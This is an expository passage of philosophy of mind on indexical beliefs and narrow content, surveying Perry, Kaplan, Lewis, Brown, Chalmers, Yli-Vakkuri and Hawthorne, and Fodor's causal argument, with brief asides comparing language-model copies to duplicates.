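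Perry came to believe that he was making a mess, and he acted on it, but it is hard to say exactly what he came to believe. On the traditional view, to believe something is to stand in a relation to a *proposition*, which is true or false once and for all, not just for one person or at one time. The sentence "I am making a mess" does not identify a proposition by itself, because another shopper who said it at the same moment would have been wrong. So the traditional philosopher has to replace "I" with something that picks out Perry no matter who is speaking.

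Perry's name cannot replace the "I" in his belief "I am making a mess". If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have looked in his cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and that belief brings back the "I". If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, believing that de Gaulle was making a mess would have stopped him just as well. Descriptions have the same problem, because he must also believe that they fit him, and they can be wrong. Suppose Perry thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket. The description would not fit him, but he would still be right that he was making a mess.

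Another option is to make the man himself part of the proposition, however anyone describes him. The belief is then *de re*, or about a particular object, as in the beliefs Kim also discussed. Perry answered by imagining mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a man with a torn sack, fails to recognise himself and says, truly, "I believe that he is making a mess." He now believes of John Perry that he is making a mess, but he speeds up to catch the man he saw.

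It also doesn't help to treat "I am making a mess" as a proposition that is true for some people at some times, rather than true or false once and for all. Perry's readers believe that it was true for him in the supermarket, and they don't bend down to tidy up sugar. Such a belief may not lead to action even when the believer is the right person at the right time. Perry imagined a professor who studies indexicals and has written "My meeting starts now" on the board. The professor has believed for hours that this sentence is true for him at noon. When noon comes, he may stay seated because he hasn't realised that it is noon now.

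The remaining possibility is a proposition that only Perry can grasp. The German logician Gottlob Frege held something like this, since he thought that everyone is presented to himself in a way that he is presented to nobody else. Perry (1977), in *Frege on Demonstratives*, doubted that a person has any such basic aspect that nobody else has. He added that if the aspect were incommunicable, he could never find out whether other people had it too. To account for "now", the view would also need thoughts for every moment that were available only at that moment. Perry later admitted that he had no conclusive argument against private propositions, but he did not think that the supermarket case forced anyone to accept them.

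### One state and two beliefs

The 1977 paper also gives a case in the opposite direction. David Hume, alone in his study in 1775, thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", meaning *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Heimson, who is a little crazy and believes he is Hume, thinks the same words in his study. However closely Heimson's inner life resembles Hume's at that moment, Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, so Perry concluded that they do not believe the same thing. Their beliefs differ because they are different people, and would still differ if the chemistry of their surroundings and the language of their communities were the same.

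Perry's solution was to distinguish the *object of belief*, which is what a person believes and is true or false, from the *belief state*, which is the condition the person is in when believing it. We classify belief states by the sentences people are ready to accept, including sentences with indexicals, and we use these states to predict action. For example, campers lost in different parts of a wilderness might take a true-or-false test. Those who mark "This is Gilmore Lake" as true, want to leave and own the same guidebook will all take the path above the shallow end of the lake in front of them. They don't all believe the same lake to be Gilmore Lake, so they share a belief state but not an object of belief.

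To adapt another of Perry's examples, suppose Anna and Ben each think "A bear is about to attack me." Anna's belief is about Anna and Ben's is about Ben, but both curl up and keep still. If instead they both believe that the bear is about to attack Anna, she curls up and he runs for help. Sorting people by what they believe would therefore separate Anna and Ben when they behave alike and put them together when they behave differently.

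A person may also have to change state to keep the same belief. Someone who believes all along that a meeting starts at noon moves from "it will begin" to "it is beginning" to "it has begun" as noon approaches and passes, and accordingly prepares, gets up or apologises. Rip Van Winkle slept for twenty years and woke up in the same states in which he had fallen asleep. He therefore acquired new, mostly false beliefs, such as that he was a young man.

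### A rule from context to content

If a belief state does not settle what someone believes, we need an account of how the two are related. Perry adapted his from the philosopher and logician David Kaplan, whose essay *Demonstratives* distinguishes two kinds of meaning, character and content. The *character* of an expression is the rule that gives its *content* in each context, where a *context* includes at least a speaker, a place, a time and a possible history of the world. Every competent speaker of English knows the character of "I", which is the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. The content of "I" on a given occasion is that person, with no description attached. Non-indexical expressions have a fixed character, which gives the same content in every context.

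Suppose Anna says "I am here now" in Oslo at noon on Monday, and Ben says it in Lima on Tuesday morning. The sentence has the same character both times. In Anna's context, that character gives the content that Anna is in Oslo at noon on Monday, and in Ben's, that Ben is in Lima on Tuesday morning. Anyone who understands the sentence knows that nobody can say it falsely, because speakers are always where they are when they speak. Yet what Anna said is not a necessary truth, since she might have been in Bergen at that time.

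Earlier logicians, including Kaplan, had tried to use only one kind of meaning. They evaluated a sentence at an index, a list of a world, a person, a place and a time, and counted it as logically true if it was true at every index. If an index may combine a person with a place where that person is not, "I am here now" is false at many indices and so fails to count as a logical truth. If the logician bans such combinations, the sentence is true at every remaining index, but so is "Necessarily, I am here now", which is in fact false. Kaplan concluded that the context in which someone speaks has to be kept separate from the circumstances in which we ask whether what they said would be true.

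Kaplan also applied the distinction between character and content to thought. In his example, experimenters raise identical twins, Castor and Pollux, under matching conditions and adjust their brains whenever they start to differ. Each twin sincerely says "My brother was born before I was," but only Castor is right. Kaplan thought that the twins were in the same psychological state, if any two people ever are, and that they believed different things because the same character gave different contents. He added in a footnote that neither twin may use a name for himself or his brother. Otherwise one would be ready to say "I am Castor" and the other would not, so their states would no longer match completely.

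### Lewis's shared object

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, drew a different lesson from Perry's examples. He had previously thought of the objects of belief as sets of possible worlds, complete ways that things might be. On that view, believing that a certain glue dissolves in acetone means believing that one lives in one of the worlds where it does. One of Perry's characters, the amnesiac Rudolf Lingens, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. He can rule out more worlds with each book, but he can't work out from the books alone which person he is or where he is standing.

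Lewis made the case more extreme by imagining two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every true proposition.

Lewis proposed that the object of a belief is a property, which the believer ascribes to himself. He called such belief *de se*. Believing an ordinary proposition is then a special case, in which one ascribes to oneself the property of living in a world where the proposition is true. On this account, Hume and Heimson both ascribe to themselves the property of having written the *Treatise*, which only Hume has. They share an object of belief as well as a state, but whether the belief is true depends on who has it.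 This fits Lewis's remark that "Beliefs are in the head", which Slater (1999) quotes in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Lewis immediately made an exception for beliefs *de re*, which in general are not in the head.

Perry and Lewis agree about nearly everything that happens in these cases, but Lewis counts what Hume and Heimson share as the thing believed, and Perry does not. So for such thoughts, a thinker's inner condition settles what he believes on Lewis's account but not on Perry's. On both accounts, the inner condition does not settle whom the belief is about, because that depends on whose condition it is.

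Lewis's account depends heavily on the notion of ascribing a property to oneself. Perry at the mirror ascribed making a mess to a man who was in fact himself, but he didn't realise that he was that man, so he did not ascribe it to himself in Lewis's sense. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever objected in 2013 that the solution comes entirely from this unexplained notion, and that replacing propositions with properties contributes nothing. According to *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015), Lewis intended the notion to be basic and unanalysable, not a case of ascribing a property to someone who turns out to be oneself. That is a fair account of Lewis's intention, but it leaves the notion unexplained.

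Kim reached a position close to Lewis's on beliefs about oneself. Kim has two brothers and believes that he does. His replica, who has no family, also says "I have two brothers" but is wrong. Stich would count these as two beliefs, but Kim counted them as one, because he and the replica each have the property of believing himself to have two brothers. Similarly, he argued, when both are hungry and want to eat, it would be odd to say that they want different things because one wants Kim to eat and the other wants the replica to eat. Kim also classified such beliefs as internal, because a person's belief "I am sitting" requires nothing to exist except that person.

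The replica believes that a jet fighter strafed him. In another note, Kim asked whether this belief is about the replica or about Kim, but did not try to settle the question. Under Kaplan's rule, the replica refers to himself when he says "I", whatever the origin of his images, so his belief is about himself and is false. It might seem to be about Kim because the vivid image in the replica's head matches something that happened to Kim.

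### Is there anything special about "I"?

Cappelen and Dever, and Ofra Magidor in a 2015 paper, objected that cases like the supermarket are ordinary failures of substitution. Two expressions can refer to the same thing even though swapping one for the other ruins an explanation of what someone did. Suppose Patrick wants to congratulate the dean, who lives next door to Frank, but Patrick has never heard of Frank. He goes downstairs if he learns that the dean is in the lobby, but stays at his desk if he learns that Frank's neighbour is there. This is puzzling, but nobody infers that thoughts about deans need a special theory, and the objectors see no more reason to infer that thoughts about oneself do.

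Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replied that most of his critics had misread him. He meant only that an indexical can convey information that another way of referring to the same thing would not. When Jane tells her office-mate Fred that the meeting starts now, Fred understands why she is dashing off, but he would not if she had said that it started at noon. Perry denied having claimed that Jane needs a mental word for "now" to run. A man who sees a full mug in front of him picks it up, and because of how human arms and eyes work, the same movement would get anyone in his position a drink. He does not need an inner "I" to tell him whose arm to move. Perry's reply corrects the misreading but doesn't answer the objection, because "the dean" also conveys something to Patrick that "Frank's neighbour" does not.

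Lewis's example of the gods gives a better answer. Patrick's problem goes away if someone tells him that the dean lives next door to Frank, but the gods already have all such information. A critic can insist that the gods still lack a proposition, if propositions are divided finely enough, or can doubt that the gods are possible, since Lewis said little to defend their possibility beyond "surely".

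The case of Hume and Heimson is harder to treat as a failure of substitution. Such failures involve a person thinking of one object in two ways, whereas Hume and Heimson think in the same way about two different people. So even if the critics are right about the sugar case, people in the same belief state can believe different things. This separation of a belief state from what is believed isn't peculiar to indexicals, though, since Oscar and his twin also think alike about different things.

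Ruth Millikan raised a different objection in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She argued that people generally don't need to take account of the relation between an indexical and its referent in order to act, and that the relations they do need to take account of are generally of other kinds. To catch a ball, one needs to know its direction and speed, and "that ball" supplies neither. In *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, Ball went further and argued that if thinking is computation with inner representations, there can be no indexical thoughts at all. This conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes to find an "I" among the formulas of Stich's syntactic theory. It is less of a threat to Perry, who sorted people by the sentences they would accept and accepted that the underlying states might contain nothing like a word.

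### From "I" to "water"

In 1979, Perry assumed that for sentences without indexicals, belief states and objects of belief would correspond perfectly. Brown (1992), in *Direct and Indirect Belief*, gives reasons to doubt this, using examples that do not depend on "I" or "now". Burge's patient is in the same belief state in both communities, but what he believes differs. Brown also discusses Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who grows up in France believing that London, which he calls "Londres", is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English there without discovering that this is the same city. Pierre can therefore have the same belief about London by being in either of two belief states.

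If we know that somebody accepts "I am making a mess", and we know who it is, we can use a simple rule to work out whom the belief is about. Nobody has stated a comparable rule for "water". The obvious attempt, following Putnam's comparison with "here", is that "water" refers to the liquid in the lakes around the speaker. But then Oscar's word would change its reference as soon as he landed on Twin Earth, just as his "here" would, which contradicts the usual verdict on slow switching. The rule would have to weigh where he learned the word against where he has lived since, and for "elm" it would also have to mention experts.

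The alternative is that "water" is not an indexical and has a fixed character. But then Oscar's word and his twin's must differ in character, because a fixed character gives one content in every context and their words have different contents. Duplicates would no longer all share the same character, so character could not describe the core state. Kaplan did not expect his theory to cover everything. He believed that proper names are not indexicals and have no meaning of the kind that fixes the reference of "I" in every context.

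Lewis's account also faces this difficulty. The arthritis patient's fear is a belief about himself, so Lewis can say that the patient and his duplicate in the other community each ascribe a property to themselves. But if Burge is right, the patient ascribes having arthritis in the thigh, while his duplicate ascribes having some wider ailment. Treating the belief as *de se* explains the role of "I" in it but not the role of "arthritis". Lewis's defender could look for a property that both men ascribe, perhaps having the disease that people around them call "arthritis", but would have to show that a frightened patient plausibly believes this.

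The rule for "I" also differs from the rule for "water" in that it always picks out somebody, because a thinker must exist to think "I". On Dry Earth, where the lakes are holograms, a thinker could be in the same state as Oscar and have no liquid around him for "water" to refer to. A more detailed rule for "water" would not remove this difference.

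## Does the core state have a content of its own?

Stich and Perry described what Oscar shares with his twin without giving it a content. Stich thought the shared state represents nothing, and Perry sorted people by the sentences they were ready to accept. If the shared state does have a content, then a thinker's internal state partly determines how he takes the world to be, even if it doesn't determine whether he is thinking of H2O or XYZ.

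In *What is a belief state?*, Brown (1987) presented Kim, Stich and Perry as sharing a hope that beliefs divide into a core and a periphery. He found the same idea in Daniel Dennett, who asked what the organism itself contributes to what it believes. Brown concluded that the core does have a content, namely whatever the person would believe in every situation where he was in that same state.

### Direct and indirect belief

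Brown compared belief with weight. A woman who flies to the moon loses most of her weight without changing inside, so her intrinsic properties alone do not determine what she weighs. But her mass is intrinsic, and a general law gives the weight of anything with that mass, wherever it is. Brown hoped that belief states are like masses and that what people believe is like weight.

A person's total inner condition determines what he would believe in each possible situation. Two people are in the same belief state if their inner conditions determine the same beliefs for every situation, so they can share a state without being exact duplicates. A person *directly* believes a proposition if he would believe it in every situation in which he was in his present belief state. His other beliefs are *indirect*. Direct beliefs, if there are any, therefore have narrow content. A full theory would include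 an account of which intrinsic properties make someone directly believe a given proposition, and rules for working out his other beliefs from his direct beliefs and his situation.

One of these rules covers beliefs about particular objects. Someone who directly believes that the tallest spy is a spy does not thereby believe that Fred is a spy, even if Fred is the tallest spy. But if he is staring at Fred and believes that the person he sees, who looks like this, is a spy, then he does believe that Fred is a spy. Brown, borrowing from Lewis, required the description to consist solely of a relation of acquaintance between the believer and the thing. He admitted that such descriptions are hard to find. Even "the longest line I see" fails, because an optical illusion can make the shorter of two lines look longer.

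Explaining the case of Burge's patient requires a rule about words, because his two communities differ only in how they use one word. Brown proposed that if a person believes a sentence to be true and is competent to use it, then he believes whatever the sentence expresses in his community. In both communities the patient believes that he has the disease called "arthritis" in his thigh. In one community he therefore believes that he has arthritis there, and in the other that he has the wider ailment. On Brown's account, the patient fears the disease itself, and he can do so because he also has a belief about its name.

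The definition does not guarantee that anyone has direct beliefs, because for each thing Oscar believes, there might be a possible duplicate who does not believe it. Brown gave three reasons to think that people do have direct beliefs, though he did not expect them to persuade the unconverted. First, following Dennett, he argued that a person's inner state suits him better to some possible worlds than to others. The state therefore picks out a set of worlds, and Brown provisionally took a proposition to be such a set. Second, he found it very difficult to see how an inner state with no content could combine with a situation to produce content in any principled way. His own analogy suggests that this is less difficult than he thought, since mass is not a kind of weight but combines with gravity to produce weight. Third, he held that we need contents that do not depend on the surroundings to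 judge whether people are rational.

### Pierre's mistake

The example behind this third reason is a puzzle that Kripke posed without offering a solution. Pierre does not realise that Londres and London are the same city. He lives in an ugly part of it and now accepts "London is not pretty", but he still accepts "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). His beliefs contradict each other, but he cannot discover this by logic alone, because he would first have to learn that both names refer to the same city.

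Brown's solution was that Pierre contradicts himself only indirectly. His deeper beliefs are that the city called "Londres" is pretty and that the city called "London" is not, and these could both be true. If the French had used "Londres" for some other British city, and Pierre had heard about that one, he could have been in the same inner state without any contradiction, so it would be unfair to blame him for the contradiction.

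Robert Stalnaker agreed that we must distinguish the world as Pierre takes it to be from the propositions that our belief reports ordinarily express. But he denied that an accurate description of Pierre's outlook must be narrow, since the outlook might depend on causes and on other people as much as the words in our reports do. That seems right about this example. Pierre's case shows that we need to separate his two ways of thinking of London, but not that every duplicate of Pierre shares them. The description "the city called 'Londres'" hardly proves that they do, because it contains the word "city", whose meaning may also depend on causes and on other people.

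### Descriptions

The most obvious candidate for narrow content is a description, and it faces the same difficulty. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, perhaps he thinks that the clear, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here is wet. His twin thinks so too. The description fits H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so it seems to give each of them the right broad content.

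Ernest Lepore, Barry Loewer and Kenneth Taylor objected that the words in the description may themselves be broad. "Liquid", for instance, has a technical meaning that may not match the look and feel of liquids. Oscar could have a duplicate in a community that uses "liquid" for very finely ground solids. We could replace "liquid" with another description, but that description may contain other broad words, and nobody knows whether repeating this would eventually leave only wholly narrow words. In 2008 Joseph Mendola tried to work out a version that avoids the problem.

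Brown, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on narrow content, suggested that narrowness comes in degrees, so a description can be useful even if it is not completely narrow. In his example, someone who sees an apple could be in the same inner state if everything but the apple's front were cut away. She would then see only the front of an apple, so "seeing the front of an apple" describes her state more narrowly than "seeing an apple". Even the narrower description would be false if she were in that state while looking at a wax copy or a hologram. In the same way, one content of a belief is narrower than another if we have to go further from the actual world to find a duplicate of the believer whose belief lacks it. Complete narrowness is then a limit, like perfect flatness, and may be a useful concept even if nothing reaches it. For many purposes nobody considers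 Twin Earth, and "water is wet" is then narrow enough.

On this measure, words that depend on chemistry score better than words that depend on other people. We have to imagine a new substance before Oscar's duplicate stops thinking about H2O. For Burge's patient, a different convention among doctors is enough to change what the thought is about. The Briton and the American who cannot tell chicory from endive already think about different things in the actual world.

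### Conceptual role

In 1986 the philosopher Ned Block made a different proposal, which does not rely on descriptions. He identified the narrow content of a mental state with its *conceptual role*, meaning how it interacts with other states in inference and decision. Suppose that a thinker has an inner symbol, \*. If the thinker believes P and believes Q, they tend to infer P\*Q, and if they believe P\*Q, they tend to infer P and to infer Q. It is natural to say that \* means "and", based only on what happens inside the thinker's head.

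This works less well for "water". Oscar's concept of water is connected with almost everything he believes about drinking, weather and plumbing. If all these connections belong to its content, then the content changes whenever he learns something about water, and the contents of most of his other concepts change with it. Philosophers call this view holism. If it is right, it is hard to tell whether Oscar has changed his beliefs about water or now means something different by "water", and two people who disagreed about plumbing would hardly ever share a concept.

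Even for "and", critics have asked whether the theory reverses the order of explanation. On a standard view, a truth table gives the meaning of "and", and the inferences are good because they fit the table. Conceptual role by itself does not specify when a thought is true. Block knew this, and asked whether narrow content is really content. He treated conceptual role as helping to determine content and left open whether it is also a kind of content. If it is not, Block's narrow content is close to Stich's syntax and gives no reason to reject Stich's claim that the core represents nothing.

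### From contexts to contents

Oscar and his twin share something that makes Oscar think about H2O, given his surroundings, and makes his twin think about XYZ, given his. Stephen White in 1982 and Jerry Fodor in 1987 proposed that this shared narrow content is a function that takes each context to the broad content a thought would have there. The function resembles Kaplan's character, but because of cases like slow switching, the context must include the thinker's past. White therefore used a function that takes the context in which a person acquired a concept and gives a second function. The second function takes the context in which the person is thinking and gives a broad content.

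Fodor pointed out that such a content can't be put into words, because any English sentence we used to state it would express a broad content instead. Valerie Walker and Stich each proposed a new notation, in which "water is wet" in brackets applies to every brain state whose broad content is that water is wet, and to the matching states of all duplicates. But this groups together states that differ in narrow content. Oscar believes that water is wet, and so does a chemist who thinks of water as H2O. Oscar's duplicate on Twin Earth has a belief about XYZ, but the chemist's duplicate has a belief about H2O, which he wrongly supposes comes out of his taps. Oscar and the chemist therefore need different narrow contents for the same broad belief, as Pierre does for his two thoughts about London. The encyclopedia credits this point to Brown's *Belief states and narrow content* (1993), which discusses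 four theses about belief that cannot all be true.

The function also has no truth value without a context. Suppose Lake Superior is full of XYZ, and Oscar and his twin both think "Lake Superior is full of water". The twin is right and Oscar is wrong, so the function they share does not determine whether either thought is true.

One way to recover truth conditions uses a device that Stalnaker introduced for another purpose. Oscar looks at a beaker of colourless liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water". Consider three ways his own planet might have turned out:

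- In context 1, he learned "water" from XYZ, and the beaker contains XYZ.
- In context 2, he learned it from H2O, and the beaker contains H2O.
- In context 3, he learned it from H2O, and the beaker contains sulphuric acid.

Each row of the table shows the broad content of his thought in one context by giving its truth value in all three worlds.

| Context of the thought | World 1: XYZ in beaker | World 2: H2O in beaker | World 3: acid in beaker |
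|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learned from XYZ | **T** | F | F |
| 2. Learned from H2O | F | **T** | F |
| 3. Learned from H2O | F | T | **F** |

In context 1, the thought is that the beaker contains XYZ, which is true only in world 1. In contexts 2 and 3, the thought is that the beaker contains H2O, so those rows are the same. The table, extended to every context, is the function White and Fodor had in mind.

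We get the *diagonal proposition* by reading the table from top left to bottom right, which gives T, T, F. None of the three rows has this pattern. If f(c) is the broad content of the thought in context c, and w(c) is the world of that context, then the diagonal proposition is true at c exactly when f(c) is true in w(c). Oscar cannot tell which row gives the content of his thought, because he doesn't know any chemistry. But he knows that he is right if the beaker contains the stuff he learned to call "water", and wrong if it contains something else. The diagonal proposition expresses this condition, and it is the same for his twin.

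So the diagonal gives the core a truth condition, which Fodor's function alone did not, but it does less to explain reference. Uriah Kriegel noted that accounts of this kind assign truth conditions to whole thoughts, and that it is not so clear how they connect the parts of a thought with things and properties in the world. The table shows when Oscar's thought is true, but it doesn't show anything that his concept of water stands for in every context.

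### What has to stay the same?

To fill in such a table we have to consider other worlds in which somebody has the same thought. In 1999 Block and Stalnaker asked what has to stay the same from one world to the next for it to count as the same thought. For Oscar's belief that water is wet, they considered three answers, and none of them worked:

- We could keep only the inner sentence, whatever it means. But in some world the same inner sentence means that dogs have fur. The diagonal of "water is wet" would then be true in a world with furry dogs and nothing resembling water.
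- We could keep the broad content. This rules out the dogs, but it rules out too much, because the belief then fails to be true on Twin Earth, where Oscar's twin is thinking truly about XYZ.
- We could keep the narrow content. This gives the right answers, but it is circular, because the table was supposed to tell us what the narrow content is.

Brown's definition of a belief state suggests another answer, which is to keep the thinker's whole inner condition. This isn't circular, and it makes the dogs much less of a problem, since a duplicate of Oscar reaches for a glass when he is thirsty and draws all the inferences Oscar does. The drawback is that it gives a content to the whole condition and not to the belief about water in particular. Brown was inclined to accept this, and suggested that a person has at root one big direct belief, a "seamless whole", and that his separate direct beliefs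 are just its logical consequences.

If so, people directly believe all the logical consequences of what they directly believe. That sounds false of a student who accepts the axioms of a logical system but has never thought of most of the theorems. Brown replied that the student lacks only the belief that certain sentences are true. But if the student directly believes that the axioms are true and the rules of inference are correct, he should also directly believe that the theorems are true, since that follows. Brown answered that nobody directly believes a rule to be correct without directly believing every one of its instances. Even simple rules, however, have infinitely many instances, and it is doubtful that anyone directly believes them all.

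Chalmers added an objection to diagonal propositions that applies whichever answer we choose. A diagonal proposition has a truth value only in worlds where the thought exists. The thought that someone is thinking ought to be false in a world without thinkers, but the diagonal proposition has no truth value there. Similarly, "I am a philosopher" ought to be true of a sleeping philosopher, even though the sleeper isn't having that thought.

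### Starting from the inside

We also need to know the broad contents before we can construct a diagonal proposition. Someone who thinks broad content results from narrow content plus surroundings would prefer to start from the internal state, and there are two well-known ways to try this.

Dennett proposed in 1982 that the content of a thinker's inner state is the set of worlds to which the thinker is ideally suited, where his actions tend to get him what he wants. This doesn't require the ability to reflect, so it works for cats and dogs too. But it also counts some things as beliefs that aren't. A baby that pulls its hand away from a hot stove is better suited to worlds where heat damages skin, but it doesn't follow that the baby believes heat damages skin. The proposal can also give the wrong content. A man who believes that a maniac wants to kill him would do much better in a world without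 the maniac, so the proposal would leave the maniac out of the content of his belief. Stalnaker suggested that Dennett must mean the worlds a person is best prepared to cope with. That helps with the maniac, but a woman who has trained in martial arts is prepared for attackers she doesn't believe in. Brown's argument for direct beliefs relied on Dennett's idea, so these cases are problems for him as well.

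On Chalmers's account, the narrow content of a thought is the set of scenarios that the thought endorses. A *scenario* is a complete way things might be that nobody could rule out by reasoning alone. To find out whether "the lakes contain water" endorses a Twin Earth scenario, Oscar supposes that the scenario is how things actually are. If the stuff in his lakes has been XYZ all along, then water is XYZ, and the lakes do contain water. So this thought endorses both the Earth scenario and the Twin Earth one. "Water is H2O" endorses the Earth scenario and excludes the Twin Earth one.

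Supposing that a scenario is actual is different from asking what would have been the case. By Putnam's reasoning, if XYZ had filled the lakes instead of H2O, the lakes would not have contained water. But if it turns out that XYZ does fill them, they contain water. Chalmers's definition supposes that the scenario is actual. Let D be a complete description of a scenario, including who the thinker is and when the thinking takes place, and let S be a sentence that expresses the thought. The thought endorses the scenario if "if D, then S" is knowable without experience. Since the thought need not occur in the scenario, "someone is thinking" can be false in a scenario with no thinkers.

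D must not contain the word "water", or we would be assuming the answer. Chalmers excluded every expression for which someone could construct a Twin Earth case, which covers most names, words for natural kinds and words that people use in deference to experts. D may still contain "I" and "now", to locate the thinker in the scenario. Critics including Laura Schroeter, Scott Soames and Sarah Sawyer have questioned whether the remaining language is rich enough to describe a world. Descriptions raised the same problem, but Chalmers needs neutral words only to specify the scenarios, not to provide a synonym for "water".

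A language model will also answer Chalmers's question. If someone describes Twin Earth and asks whether the lakes there contain water, every copy of the model will compute the same probabilities for its reply, whichever planet it is on. But the reply would be weak evidence of narrow content, because the model's training text probably includes a lot of discussion of Putnam.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson started instead from conscious experience. They argued that some content depends only on what a person's experience is like, which in turn depends only on what is inside the person. If aliens built an exact copy of your brain and fed it signals that kept its activity matched to yours, Horgan, Tienson and George Graham found it plausible that the copy would have your experiences and so share many of your thoughts. Opponents deny both premises, and some hold that experience itself depends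 on the surroundings. The argument is also most convincing for perception. To cover Oscar's belief about water, it needs the further claim that believing something has a feel of its own. It applies to a language model only if the model has experiences.

### Rooms 250 and 251

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne attacked the whole project in *Narrow Content* (2018). They granted that one can assign contents to thoughts so that the matching thoughts of duplicates always get the same content, for example by giving every thought the same content. But they doubted that any such assignment is useful. They said a thought's content should at least settle whether the thought is true, given the circumstances in which it occurs.

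Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Varnsen is right, but his duplicate is wrong, because he is in room 251. If their thoughts have the same content, and content is a function from possible worlds to truth values, then the thoughts should have the same truth value, since both men are in the same world. The obvious repair is to let the truth value also depend on who is thinking. Similar cases show that it must depend on the time too, so contents become functions from a world, a thinker and a time to a truth value. Diagonal propositions and Lewis's self-ascribed properties already have roughly this form, so most defenders of narrow content can accept the argument this far.

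The next case is Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. He has two thoughts at once, one in each hemisphere, and would express either of them as "Kit is human". In the left-hand thought, "Kit" refers to a person on his left, and in the right-hand thought it refers to a wax figure on his right that looks exactly like that person. The two thoughts are alike in themselves and in their relations to everything else inside him, so a narrow assignment must give them the same content. Since they also occur in the same world, in the same thinker and at the same time, they should have the same truth value, but the first is true and the second is false.

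Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne constructed more cases to defeat each further parameter one could add, such as the location of the thought. They thought only extreme measures would work, such as making truth depend on the individual thought. The same content could then be true for one thought and false for another in the same head at the same moment, a form of relativism they found unattractive.

Some critics reject the Mirror Man example itself. Chalmers and Ethan Jerzak suggested that mirror images are not exactly alike, and Anandi Hattiangadi suggested that the two hemispheres are in effect two thinkers. Hattiangadi's suggestion seems natural for the closest computing analogue, in which two users who each have a friend called Kit send identical prompts to one machine at the same moment. It would be reasonable to treat the two runs of the model as separate systems. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne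 designed other examples to resist both replies.

Another reply is to assign one content to the thinker as a whole instead of assigning contents to single thoughts. Jerzak noted that this suits a holistic view like Stalnaker's, and it also suits Brown's single big direct belief. Alex Byrne defended such assignments, but he thought they would only make matters worse for narrow content, and that the case against internalism becomes stronger in a more traditional framework than the one in the book. In their response to him, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded that some of their objections to whole-thinker contents were not decisive. They described a version that Mirror Man would not threaten, though they expected that other cases would.

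Chalmers was also willing to consider letting truth depend on the individual thought, since people can think "the thinker of this very thought is human", and whether that is true depends on which thought it is. Jeff Speaks replied that if this view is to give the right results about what we can know without experience, it collapses into a weaker one that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call quasi-internalism. On the weaker view, content depends only on what is internal to the thinker, but that includes which thinker it is and which particular thoughts they have. Chalmers thought this might still be internalist enough to be interesting. But exact duplicates need not share such content, so it is not narrow. For example, two machines running the same weights on the same prompt could differ in this content because they are different machines.

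## Does the core state explain everything the whole belief explains?

The core state might explain what people do even if nobody can say what content it has. Kim's Explanatory Thesis implies that psychologists need nothing else to explain behaviour. Fodor defended a similar claim in *Psychosemantics* (1987). But he also held that mental states explain behaviour because of their content, so he concluded that the core state must have content too.

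### Fodor's causal argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines the argument roughly as follows:

1. Mental states causally explain behaviour by virtue of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers, meaning its capacities to produce effects, are intrinsic to it, so duplicates share them.
3. Broad content is not intrinsic, so duplicates may differ in it.
4. Therefore mental states have a content that all duplicates share, and this narrow content explains behaviour.

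Premise 3 comes from Putnam and Burge. Premise 1 is common sense, as when we say that Maria gets up because she believes the kettle has boiled. Stich would reject premise 1, but he and Fodor both need something like premise 2, because both think that whatever explains behaviour must be shared by duplicates.

One reason to accept premise 2 is that causes act locally, as Kim also held. Fodor argued that if Oscar's thoughts and his twin's had different causal powers, the liquid in the lakes would have to affect a man's mind without affecting his brain, and that no mechanism does this.

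The other reason is that we have to compare people's powers in the same place. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a hundred-kilogram weight that somebody on Earth cannot, but this doesn't make the astronaut stronger. Likewise, Oscar gets H2O when he turns on the tap and his twin gets XYZ, but this doesn't give them different powers, because each would get the other's liquid in the other's kitchen.

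Fodor also offered an analogy in which every particle in the universe is called an H-particle while his dime lies heads up and a T-particle while it lies tails up. He can change the kind of every particle by turning over the dime, but no physicist should care. He thought that psychologists who classified Oscar's thoughts by the chemistry of the lakes would be making the same mistake as physicists who classified particles by the dime.

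### Local causes and broad classifications

Burge agreed that causation is local, but he denied that this restricts how scientists may classify things. On his view, the lakes help to determine which thought Oscar has without acting on his mind by some secret route, just as an organ's normal place in the body helps to determine which organ it is. Burge imagined an organ that is similar to a heart but whose function is to pump waste. Even if a surgeon could successfully replace either organ with the other, a biologist could reasonably distinguish them.

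Egan also points out that geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed, and that biologists would count animals exactly like pterodactyls as a new species if they had evolved from different ancestors. She then imagines two identical answering machines, one sold to single people and the other to the Isle of View Hotel. The first greets callers with "I love you" and the second with "Isle of View", which sounds the same. A linguist would correctly say that the machines produce different messages, and an engineer would correctly say that they are the same machine.

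In the same way, Oscar can ask for water and his twin for something else, even though their brains match. Egan points out that this doesn't help Burge much, because the difference might be due entirely to the surroundings, as it is with the machines. We would still need a reason to say that the twins' mental states differ.

Her examples show that scientists may classify things by their surroundings, but not that psychologists gain anything by doing so. Egan thinks the main problem with H-particles is that they explain nothing that ordinary physics doesn't already explain. So we have to ask whether distinguishing Oscar's thoughts from his twin's explains anything. The philosopher Brian Loar imagined finding a diary with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We know why the writer stayed ashore without knowing whether she lived on Earth or Twin Earth, and finding out would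 not improve the explanation.

### Planets and jade

By 1991, Fodor accepted that some relational properties, such as being a planet, affect causal powers. A planet follows a different path from an identical rock that orbits no star, so it collides with different things. Fodor therefore needed a test that would include being a planet but exclude being an H-particle and having a certain broad content.

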